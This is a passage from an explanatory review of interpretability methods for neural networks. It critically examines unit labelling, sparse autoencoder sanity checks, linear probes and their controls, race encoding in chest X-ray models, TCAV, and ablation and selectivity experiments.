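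To score a description, the researchers generate text that fits it and measure how well the unit's activation separates this text from ordinary text. The score is an AUC, where 0.5 is chance. For units in GPT-2 XL, the best of each unit's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method that produces one description per unit.

This comparison favours PRISM because it gets five attempts. The average over all five descriptions was 0.65, about the same as the single description. When the researchers gave units descriptions written for other units, the best of five also scored 0.65. It is fairer to compare PRISM's 0.85 with that second score, and the gain is still clear. PRISM had no such lead on features from sparse autoencoders.

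The AUC used here also fails the missing-labels test, because it doesn't drop when a description covers only part of what activates the unit. This weakness favours the method, which deliberately splits a unit's behaviour into five narrow pieces. A high score shows that one piece is real, but not that the five together cover everything that activates the unit.

The method always writes five descriptions per unit, so a unit with one concept gets five similar descriptions. It measures how much they differ in meaning and treats a large difference as a sign of polysemanticity. One of the researchers also rated six units by hand, and those ratings agreed well with the automatic measure, although six is a very small sample. The excerpts all come from the top 1% of activations, so the descriptions don't cover weak responses.

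### Labels for untrained networks

If a labelling method finds equally good labels in a network that has learned nothing, good labels can't show what training produced. Most of the recent work on this question concerns features from *sparse autoencoders* rather than single units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a layer's activations, **x**, as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

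**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ

The directions far outnumber the layer's units, but for any one input almost all the weights *z* are zero. Each weight, called a *latent*, behaves like an extra unit, and researchers label it as they would a unit. They hope latents will separate the concepts that share units in superposition.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders on a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each latent and then judged, from the label alone, whether the right words were highlighted in new excerpts. As a control, the researchers gave every word in the input a new random code each time it appeared.

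In the largest model, the label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The two versions' scores differed more in small models, and an earlier study of single-layer models had found that label scores were a good way to distinguish trained models from random ones.

Labels for latents in random networks can be accurate. These latents mostly respond to one word or a few, probably because a random network passes its input along in scrambled form and the autoencoder can unscramble some of it. A label such as "the word 'river'" may therefore describe one of them perfectly well. Latents became less tied to particular words in the later layers of the trained models, but not in those of the random ones. Heap and colleagues had to look at what the labels described to tell the two kinds of network apart, because the scores alone didn't distinguish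 them.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead and left the language model trained. In one version they fixed the directions **d** at random values. In another they let the autoencoder learn the directions but fixed at random the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent. In a third they let the directions move up to about 37 degrees from a random start, which leaves real room for learning. They report a label score of 0.87 for these partly random autoencoders, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. Even with the room for learning in the third version, this result means that a good label score is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions the model itself uses.

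People also find patterns in random directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which annotators read the sentences that most strongly activated various directions in a language model. They saw a pattern in 80% of cases for single units and 82% for random directions, but only 14% for sentences picked at random. The sentences that most strongly activate almost any direction seem to have something in common, so someone who reads only those is likely to find a label.

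Label scores are also noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), scores depended more on the choice of text, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the exact wording than on the autoencoder being tested. According to *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), the test data can contain shortcuts that let a scorer predict activations without using the label. As a control, the paper trains a scorer with the label left blank.

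These results all concern language models, and the evidence for object units in image classifiers is stronger. As described earlier, network dissection finds far fewer concepts after a random rotation of the units, and object units appear in a scene network only once training is under way. The method of labelling may explain part of the difference. An annotator who can name any pattern will nearly always find one. Network dissection requires a unit to overlap with outlines of a concept chosen in advance, and even a 4% overlap is harder to get by accident than a plausible description.

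## What does it show when a probe can read out a concept the network was not trained on?

A layer can carry a concept even if no single unit in it deserves the concept's name, and a probe can find it there. To train a probe for airplanes, researchers run labelled pictures through the frozen network and record the activations *u*₁ to *u*ₙ of one layer. A linear probe then calculates

*p*(airplane) = σ(*w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*)

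where σ turns the sum into a probability. Training adjusts only the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The researchers then test the probe on new pictures and compare its accuracy with that of guessing.

A probe can be much more accurate than any single unit. Suppose a layer has 200 units, and an airplane in the picture raises each unit's average activation by a fifth of that unit's standard deviation. The units otherwise vary independently, and half the pictures show an airplane. The best cutoff on any one unit is right 54% of the time, which is too low to call it an airplane unit, but a probe that adds up all 200 activations is right 92% of the time.

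### Overlearning

Song and Shmatikov call it *overlearning* when a network comes to recognise sensitive concepts outside its training objective. They trained networks on simple tasks, then trained probes on the last layer before the output.

| Network's task | Probe predicts | Probe's accuracy | Majority guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face | Race | 62.2% | 42.5% |
| Gender of a face (other photographs) | Which of 500 people it is | 33.7% | 1.4% |
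| Indoors or outdoors | Which of 365 kinds of scene it is | 31.0% | 1.4% |
| Score of a review | Which of 137 people wrote it | 33.1% | 15.9% |

They describe overlearned concepts as neither finer nor coarser versions of the labels. Race fits this description, but identity and scene type are more like finer versions, since each person has one gender label and a bedroom is always indoors. That overlap explains little of the result. Someone who knew only a person's gender and guessed the most common man or woman would be right at most 2.8% of the time.

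The probes could also read race from gender classifiers trained on faces of only one race. Their accuracy was between 60.8% and 62.0%, depending on which race the classifier was trained on, almost the same as for the network trained on all races.

It is less clear that the networks *learned* these concepts from their tasks. Song and Shmatikov compared their probes with guessing, but not with probes on an untrained network. The indoor/outdoor classifier also started with convolutional layers already trained on ImageNet, and those layers could have supplied much of the information about scenes.

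They also tried to remove the concepts during training, which they call *censoring*. One method trains the network against an adversary, a second network that tries to predict the concept from the layer, and rewards the first network when the adversary fails. The other limits how much information the layer keeps about the concept and about the input in general.

| Probe predicts | No censoring | Adversary | Limited information |
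|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 62.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Person | 33.7% | 30.2% | 10.6% |
| Scene | 31.0% | 12.6% | 2.3% |

Censoring lowered the networks' accuracy on their own tasks by 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points, but it left some of the information in place. Song and Shmatikov trained another network to translate the censored activations into those of a network that recognises the concept. Using these translations, probes on the adversarially censored layers identified race 59.4% of the time and the person 40.4% of the time. The figure for the person is higher than the ordinary probe achieved on the uncensored layer, so that probe had probably missed some information there too.

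Song and Shmatikov conclude that censoring can't prevent overlearning without destroying a network's accuracy, but their result for scenes looks like an exception. After censoring, a probe identified the kind of scene with 2.3% accuracy, or 3.1% after translation, which is about what knowing "indoors" or "outdoors" would allow. Censoring lowered the network's own accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, so a network can do this task well with little information about the kind of scene. The uncensored network may still have used such information, because retraining may have led the censored one to a different solution.

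### What should a probe be compared with?

A probe may succeed because training built the concept into the layer, because the concept was easy to read from the input all along, or because the probe itself learned the task. Comparisons with other probes help to separate these possibilities:

- *Raw input*: train the same kind of probe on the pixels. If it does equally well, the network hasn't made the concept any easier to read.
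- *Untrained network*: train the probe on the same architecture with random weights. If it does equally well, training the network added nothing that this probe can detect.
- *Random labels*: train the probe to predict labels that mean nothing. If it does well, it is good at memorising.

The random-label control comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as "noun" or "verb", from ELMo, a language model. For the control, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one fixed tag out of 45, so "walk" might be tagged as an adjective in every sentence. These random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is a probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones.

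| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Song and Shmatikov used probes with two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units, to read out race and identity, and didn't test whether those probes could also learn arbitrary labels.

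Hewitt and Liang also tested a largely untrained network, which used random weights to combine ELMo's trained representations of single words. A linear probe on this network identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, less than a percentage point below a linear probe on the trained layer. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so knowing the word is usually enough to predict it.

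Random labels are still a common control, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but selectivity is hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table could solve the control task without learning any weights. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the network had random weights, so this accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. A layer that makes words easy to identify tends to have low selectivity, even if it also represents grammar well. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity, because either measure alone is easy to game.

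### Concepts that could not have helped

Even a probe that passes all these controls shows only that the layer contains the information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested whether probes can distinguish a concept the network might use from one it did not need for its task.

The networks judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One set trained only on sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Another set trained on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs. Probes then had to tell past from present in new sentences, where guessing would be right half the time. For one type of network, the probe scored 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training. Results were similar for probes that tested whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

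Much of this information came from *word embeddings*, lists of numbers for individual words that an earlier system had learned from other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy for tense in networks of this type fell to around 60%. That was still above chance, and accuracy was still almost the same whether or not the training sentences had varied in tense.

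The next experiment used artificial strings instead of ordinary language. Networks had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, while the letter *c* appeared at random places in half of the strings. A probe could detect the *c* well above chance. It was less accurate on smaller networks, even though they did the task about as well. A network with spare capacity apparently keeps some information that it doesn't need for the task.

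Song and Shmatikov's single-race experiment has the same design, since race never varied in the training photographs. The probe identified race about as well from these networks, which had no chance to learn whether race helps in classifying gender, as from one that had that chance. This is often considered the most alarming of their results, but it also suggests that a probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the network uses the concept.

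Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. If a good probe can't find a concept, the network is less likely to rely on it. This still depends on the probe, because a linear probe on an early layer can miss information that later layers combine nonlinearly.

### Race in chest X-rays

The difference between containing information and using it matters most when a concept should play no part in a decision. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists can't do. The networks reached an AUC of about 0.97 for Black patients, where 0.5 is chance.

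They then took a network trained only to detect disease, froze it, and replaced its last layer with a new one trained to predict race, which amounts to a linear probe. Its AUC was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients. Predicting race from the patients' disease labels alone gave AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.61, so the network's activations contained more information about race than those labels did.

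Banerjee and colleagues conclude that such networks are likely to learn cues to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making". The probe is weak evidence for either claim. They didn't compare it with a probe on an untrained network, which their other experiments suggest might also have done better than chance. Networks trained to predict race could still do so from X-rays shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, or from most ninths of the image taken alone. Because information about race is spread so widely through the image, a network could easily pass some of it along without having learned anything about race.

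Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) object to the second half in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They point out that two tasks can use the same features with different weights, so the answer to one is irrelevant to the other. In an invented example, let *d* be 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, and let *g* be 1 for group A and −1 for group B. A layer has two units, *x*₁ = *d* + *g* and *x*₂ = *d* − *g*. The network's disease score is their sum.

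| Patient | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Disease score, *x*₁ + *x*₂ | Probe for the group, *x*₁ − *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, group A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ill, group B | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Healthy, group A | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Healthy, group B | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The probe identifies the group perfectly, and the group affects both units, but the group has no effect on the disease score. If the score were *x*₁ alone, it would depend on the group, and the probe's result would be the same. Glocker and colleagues therefore call a successful probe a necessary but not sufficient condition for use. They also recommend running the probe on an untrained network and on one trained on ordinary photographs.

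One reason to suspect that disease detectors use a patient's race is that they perform differently across groups. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that such networks consistently underdiagnosed under-served groups, labelling more of their ill patients as healthy. Glocker and colleagues saw the same pattern in one collection, where a network wrongly reported "no finding" for 25% of Black patients with a finding and 19% of White ones. But the groups also differed in age and in how common each disease was. After the researchers resampled the test patients to even out these differences, the rates were 21% and 20%.

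For fluid around the lungs, however, resampling hardly changed the gap. The false alarm rate was 15% for Black patients and 22% for White patients before resampling, and 16% and 22% after. The network might be using race to detect the fluid, or the groups might differ in some way that the resampling didn't correct. Even equal error rates wouldn't rule out that the network uses race, since the effects of using it could cancel out across patients.

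Later work has found similar information in many other networks. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that age, race and sex can be read from frozen networks trained to detect disease in X-rays and in images of skin and eyes. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a linear probe on a network trained without disease labels predicted patients' demographics better than three radiologists did, although the probe was trained for this task and the radiologists had no practice at it.

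Some researchers now try to connect the information a probe reads out to the network's behavior. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* measures whether networks that encode an attribute more strongly also treat groups more unequally. If they do, that is better evidence that the networks use the attribute than a probe result alone, though a third factor could cause both. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) also treat encoding and use as separate questions in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*.

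### Ranking single units

A linear probe has one weight per unit, so researchers can also use it to search for the units that matter most for a concept. They rescale the units to have the same spread, train the probe and rank the units by the size of their weights. Radford and colleagues found the sentiment unit in a similar way.

The ranking describes how the *probe* uses the units, and the network's own weights may be quite different. In the X-ray example, the disease score does not depend on the group, even though it depends on both *x*₁ and *x*₂, which tie for first place in a probe for the group.

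A high rank by probe weight doesn't guarantee that a unit detects the concept. Suppose one unit's activation is the sum of an airplane signal and the picture's brightness, and another's is the brightness alone. A probe can recover the airplane signal perfectly by subtracting the second activation from the first. Both units get equally large weights, although the second carries no information about airplanes.

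A unit that the network uses can also rank low. If two units are near copies and the probe's training penalises using many units, the probe may give all the weight to one of them even if the network uses the other. For these reasons, a ranking is best treated as a list of candidates to test by intervention, as Radford and colleagues did with the sentiment unit.

### From a probe to a direction

*TCAV*, or Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, combines a probe with the network's own later calculations. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe it as a way to ask, for instance, how sensitive the output "zebra" is to stripes:

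1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Train a linear probe to tell them apart from one layer's activations.
3. Take the direction **v** in which the probe's score for "striped" rises fastest. This is the concept activation vector.
4. For each picture of a zebra, calculate how the network's score for "zebra" would change if the activations moved very slightly along **v**.
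5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which the score would rise.

If *h* is the score for "zebra" as a function of the layer's activations **u**, the quantity in step 4 is the directional derivative

*S* = ∇*h*(**u**) · **v**

where ∇*h* lists how sensitive the score is to each unit. Random pictures also produce a direction, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random pictures. They keep a concept only if the share differs reliably from one half.

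In the X-ray example, the group's direction is proportional to (1, −1), and the sensitivity of the disease score is (1, 1). Their dot product is proportional to 1 − 1 = 0, so the method correctly finds no dependence on the group. If the score were *x*₁ alone, the dot product would be positive. TCAV can therefore distinguish two networks that give identical probe results.

Kim and colleagues tested it on networks whose behaviour they could check. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom, which was always correct for some networks and often random for others. They then measured accuracy on pictures without words, to see how far each network relied on the picture. TCAV's scores closely matched these results. (People who looked at saliency maps for the same networks did much worse.)

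In widely used image classifiers, TCAV linked "striped" to zebras and "red" to fire engines, as expected. It also linked "female" to aprons, although gender wasn't among the networks' labels. This is stronger evidence than a probe for gender would be, but its meaning depends on what the "female" direction represents. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes. That direction evidently includes suits, and the "female" direction could likewise include clothing or kitchens.

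TCAV can also give a misleading result even when its direction represents the concept perfectly. In the invented runway-and-harbour network, an airplane raises both scores equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. But TCAV measures the effect on one score at a time, so for "runway" it would give airplanes the highest possible result, and would do so again if the test were repeated. Applying TCAV to the difference between the two scores would avoid this mistake.

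The result also doesn't reflect the size of the effect, because step 5 counts a tiny increase the same as a big one. A derivative describes only a very small change in the activations. A network's score may rise slightly when an airplane signal gets a little stronger, but its answer could stay the same if the signal were removed entirely.

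## Do the network's decisions depend on these units?

TCAV measures how a score responds to a very small change in a layer. Ablation makes a large change, usually by setting a unit to zero. It is the most direct test of whether the network uses a unit, but its results are easy to misread.

### What can go wrong with ablation

Setting a unit to zero can create activations that never occur when the network runs normally. Suppose a unit's activation is always between 5 and 7, and the next layer adds it to the score for "runway" and subtracts a constant 6. Together, these normally change the score by at most 1. Setting the unit to zero lowers the score by 5 to 7 on every picture, so the network may stop answering "runway" altogether, even though the unit provided very little information. Fixing the unit at its average of 6 would avoid this.

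The average isn't always better, though. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed growing numbers of units from an image classifier and found that setting them to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages. This is probably because units in such networks are often off. A unit that outputs 0 for nine pictures out of ten and 10 for the tenth has an average of 1, a value it never takes.

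Other units may carry the same information. Suppose two units each output 1 for an airplane, and the network answers "runway" if their sum is at least 1. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the answer, but removing both does. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) attributes a network's robustness to ablation partly to this kind of *redundancy*, in which several units represent the same feature.

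A drop in accuracy doesn't confirm the unit's label, either. If unit 150, the airplane unit, also responds to tarmac, removing it removes both signals, and the network may have relied only on the tarmac signal.

### Overall accuracy and single classes

Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks depend more on selective units than on others. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They scored each unit with the selectivity measure that compares its average activation for the class that activates it most with its average activation for all the other classes. Then they removed the units one at a time and measured how much the loss rose on test pictures.

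In the digit network, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage done by removing it (a correlation of 0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network, removing more selective units did less damage (a correlation of −0.428), mainly because of the early layers. There was no relationship in the later layers. Removing selective units from the ImageNet network did no more damage than removing others.

Morcos and colleagues also found that networks which depend heavily on single units tend to generalise badly. Networks that had to memorise shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster as units were removed. Among 200 networks trained on the real CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new pictures also withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. They concluded that selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them to understand a network "may be misleading".

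That selectivity measure is weak, as the "maypole" and "chainsaw" unit showed. Their measure of damage also averages over all classes, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) argued in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that this average hides the damage that matters.

One of their examples is a unit that responds to beds, in a network that classifies 365 kinds of scene. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Each class has the same number of test pictures, so the overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops. Youth hostels and bedrooms together contribute (23 + 15) / 365, or about 0.1 percentage points, which is about half of the overall drop.

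Removing any one unit from the last convolutional layer lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point, but for more than half of the units, it lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points.

The largest of 365 drops will be a few points by chance, so these figures need a comparison. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random, as in the earlier rotation test, and removed random directions instead of units. This reduced accuracy on the worst-affected classes less than removing single units did.

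The two studies are compatible, because Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, although it reduced accuracy more for the worst-affected class. The overall drop is useful for deciding how to shrink a network without losing accuracy, but explaining why the network answered "bedroom" requires the drop for bedrooms.

The total size of a unit's weights, and not only what the unit responds to, predicted both kinds of damage. A researcher can therefore partly predict whether a unit matters without looking at any images.

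How much a network depends on single units also varies with its training. Zhou and colleagues retrained the scene network while switching off a random half of the last convolutional layer's units at each step. The standard version does this only in later layers. With half of the units missing at each step, the retrained network could not rely on just one of them to detect beds, for example. Removing a single unit from the last convolutional layer then reduced accuracy on any one class much less, and far fewer of the layer's units matched a concept. Overall accuracy was 2% lower.

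### Twenty units for ski resorts

Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from the layer that contains unit 150. For each kind of scene, they ranked all 512 units in the layer by how much removing each one alone hurt the network's ability to tell that scene from the others. They used training pictures to rank the units and separate test pictures to measure the effect of removing groups, so the results aren't due to picking units that happened to matter for the test pictures.

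| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The "ski resort" figures are balanced accuracies, which make the damage look smaller than it is. If the network almost never calls another scene a ski resort, a balanced accuracy of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. That falls to about 28% after the loss of four units and about 7% after the loss of 20.

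The ski resort result extends to other classes. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important units for each class in turn, balanced accuracy for that class fell to 53.0% on average. Keeping only those 20 and removing the other 492 lowered it by an average of 3.6%.

Accuracy near chance shows that the network's answers depend on those 20 units, but not that the other 492 carry no information about ski resorts. The network was not retrained after the removal, and it picks a class only when that class scores higher than all 364 others. If removing the 20 units lowers the "ski resort" score by 3 on every ski resort picture, and that score is usually 2 above the next highest, the network will almost never answer "ski resort". The remaining units might still separate ski resorts from other scenes quite well, which could be tested with a probe.

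Bau and colleagues chose the four most important units for ski resorts by how much removing them reduced accuracy, and looked at the labels afterwards. The labels are snow, mountains, houses and trees, which suit a ski resort well, but "person", "sky" or "fence" would have seemed fitting too. The result shows that a few units matter to each class, but it doesn't show that a unit matters because it detects what its label names. The snow unit, for instance, might matter because it responds to large white areas.

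Bau and colleagues also made tiny changes to pictures so that the network misclassified them. When the changes made it classify a ski resort as a bedroom, the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and the units for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Across 1,000 pictures altered in this way, the units whose activity changed most were those most important to the original class and the false one. Causing a misclassification requires changing the scores of those two classes, and these units affect those scores most, so we would expect this result whatever the units detect.

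The main paper doesn't report which classes lose accuracy when unit 150 is removed. The unit detects airplanes, at least in the weak sense, but we don't know whether the network's "runway" classifications depend on it.

### Choosing the units by their labels

A stricter test would start from the label and make a prediction that could fail. For airplanes, it might go like this:

1. Select the units labelled "airplane" before measuring any damage.
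2. Write down which classes should suffer, such as "airfield", "hangar" and "runway".
3. Remove the units and measure the drop for all 365 classes.
4. Within the predicted classes, compare pictures that show an airplane with pictures that don't. The first group should suffer more.
5. Repeat the test with units that have other labels but similar weights and activity.

Step 4 helps distinguish an airplane unit from a tarmac unit. Removing either would hurt recognition of "runway", but removing a tarmac unit would hurt it as much for pictures of empty runways as for pictures of runways with airplanes. Step 5 is necessary because large weights alone make a unit important. If the worst-hit class were random, it would be one of the five aviation classes only 1.4% of the time, so even one correct prediction would be informative.

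Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, propose a similar test. If a network depends on curve-selective units, removing them should reduce its accuracy on round objects, and removing the most selective units should reduce it the most. They also propose removing combinations of units that represent curves. If this reduced accuracy more than removing single units did, the network would depend more on the combination than on any single unit.

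In 2018, Zhou and colleagues ran a test close to the stricter one. They used a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's IoU with each of about 1,200 concepts, which class's accuracy would fall most if the unit were removed. They trained the classifier on units from three scene networks and tested it on units from two others, which differed only in their random starting weights. It predicted the right class for 38.67% of units, far more often than random guessing among 365 classes would.

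This is good evidence that what a unit detects is related to what it does. It is weaker evidence for labels, because the classifier used all the overlap scores, not only the best one, and learned from examples which scores go with which damage. A person who predicts "bedroom" from the label "bed" has no such training. The concepts also did not predict damage noticeably better than simpler statistics. They gave correct predictions for 198 of 512 units (38.67%, with 256 units per network), compared with 196 for the correlation between a unit's activation and each class's predicted probability, and 195 for the selectivity measure that Morcos and colleagues used.

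The clearest success comes from a GAN that produces pictures of churches. Bau and colleagues ranked the units of one layer by their overlap with trees and removed the top 20. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed the same, and where a tree had hidden part of a building, the GAN filled in walls and windows.

Switching on 20 units chosen for their overlap with doors added new doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited the building, but hardly ever added one to the sky or a tree. So the effect of these units depends on what else is in the picture.

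Here the label came first and the prediction was correct. But almost half of the tree area remained, so other units must draw trees too, and the test covers groups of 20 units rather than single ones. A label is also easier to connect with the output in a generator, where the output is a picture that either contains trees or doesn't. In a classifier, someone has to work out which scenes should depend on trees.

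### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation tests a network that learned to work with the unit in place. It can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit at all. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed what the network learns, by adding a term to the loss:

loss = −Σ *y*_c log *ŷ*_c − α · *S*

The first term of the loss is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where *y*_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and *ŷ*_c is the probability the network gives to class c. *S* is the class selectivity of the network's units, calculated with the measure from the 2018 study and averaged within each convolutional layer, then across layers. Because training lowers the loss, a positive α makes units more selective and a negative α makes them less selective.

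The effect of reducing selectivity depended on the network:

| Network and pictures | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Up from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 2.5 times lower | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times lower | Down by about 2% |
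| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | Down by about 1% |

Increasing selectivity, by contrast, reduced accuracy even at the smallest α tested. At α = 5, the ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

A network could avoid the penalty by shifting its selectivity from single units to combinations of units, which the added term doesn't measure. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the most class-selective combinations they could find. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the selectivity hadn't just moved to combinations, except possibly in the last two convolutional layers, where the most selective combinations stayed about as selective as before. In scene classifiers, most object units are in the late layers, so the result is least conclusive for the layers that matter most here.

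In a summary of this research, Meta AI (2020) compares selectivity to a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but doesn't propel it. It also reports that less selective networks handled blur and noise better but were easier to fool with deliberately altered pictures. Selectivity therefore seems to make some difference to how a network works, even where it hardly affects accuracy.

The experiments are about selectivity for *classes*, the categories that the network learns to name. The penalty on class selectivity also suppresses units for some unlabelled concepts, but not others. Suppose people appear in half of the pictures of every scene class. A unit that responds only to people has the same average activation on every class, so its class selectivity is 0 and the penalty does not affect it. An airplane unit that is active on every picture in five aviation classes and inactive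 on the other 360 would score 0.98, and the penalty would suppress it.

Even training a network with a penalty on concept selectivity wouldn't settle whether an ordinary network uses its concept units, because the penalised network may solve the task in a different way, like the censored networks of Song and Shmatikov. One network can recognise bedrooms without a bed unit, which is compatible with the finding that another network misclassifies many bedrooms when its bed unit is removed.

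### Removing the sentiment unit

Radford and colleagues had concluded that a single unit holds almost all the sentiment information in their language model. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by training classifiers on the model's 4,096 units with and without it. They used four collections of reviews:

| Units the classifier can use | Film review sentences (SST) | Short film reviews | Customer reviews | Full film reviews (IMDB) |
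|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Without the sentiment unit, accuracy never fell by more than 0.7 points, and on one collection it rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the SST sentences, each using 100 randomly chosen units. Most were more accurate than the sentiment unit alone.

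This refutes the claim that nearly all the information is in one unit. Radford and colleagues inferred that the other units contain little information because they add little to what the sentiment unit provides, but units that repeat the same information would also add little. The sentiment unit is still unusual, since it takes about 100 ordinary units to match it.

In this experiment, Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after each removal, so the classifier could switch to other units. The language model's later calculations can't adjust in this way, and the experiment didn't measure whether the model got worse at its task of predicting the next character. The result is therefore about which units carry information, and leaves open whether the model uses this one. Leavitt and Morcos, in their paper on falsifiable research, cite the experiment as a case where ablating a unit barely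 affects the network, a claim slightly stronger than the experiment supports.

The better evidence that the model uses the unit is that Radford and colleagues could make it write favourable or unfavourable reviews by fixing the unit's value. But this shows that the output *can* respond to the unit, not that it normally does. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) likewise treats its results on directions in a newer language model as evidence of sensitivity, not of normal reliance. Shifting the model's activations by 5% of their size along a denoised direction for pleasant versus unpleasant emotion changed its preference for "positive" over "negative" by 0.80 on sentences from film reviews, compared with at most 0.22 for any of 50 random directions. A probe-like direction trained on sentiment itself had a larger effect (1.19), so the emotion direction may work only because it overlaps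 with sentiment.

### Where probes succeed and where ablation hurts

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared the units that help a probe with the units whose removal hurts the network, using four image classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each class and layer, they sorted the units into 16 equal groups by how much more a unit responds to that class than to others and how active it is on average. They trained a probe on each group to recognise the class. Then they removed the group from the network and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

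Probes did well both with units that respond more to the class than to other pictures and with units that respond *less* to it. Removing the units that respond less did not affect how well the network recognised the class. Recognition fell most when the units removed were both the most selective for the class and the most active. Removing one such group lowered the correct answer for bookcases by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking, but no group lowered it by more than 60 for juncos, a kind of bird.

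Some of this mismatch comes from setting units to zero. Suppose a unit has an activation of 4 on most pictures and 0 on juncos. An activation of 0 is then excellent evidence of a junco for a probe, but setting the unit to zero can't change the network's answer for a junco, because the unit is already at 0. The network may still use the unit to avoid calling other birds juncos, but that would show up only on pictures of other birds, and Hayne and colleagues measured damage only on pictures of the class itself. Setting units to zero also makes very active units look more important, because it changes their activations more.

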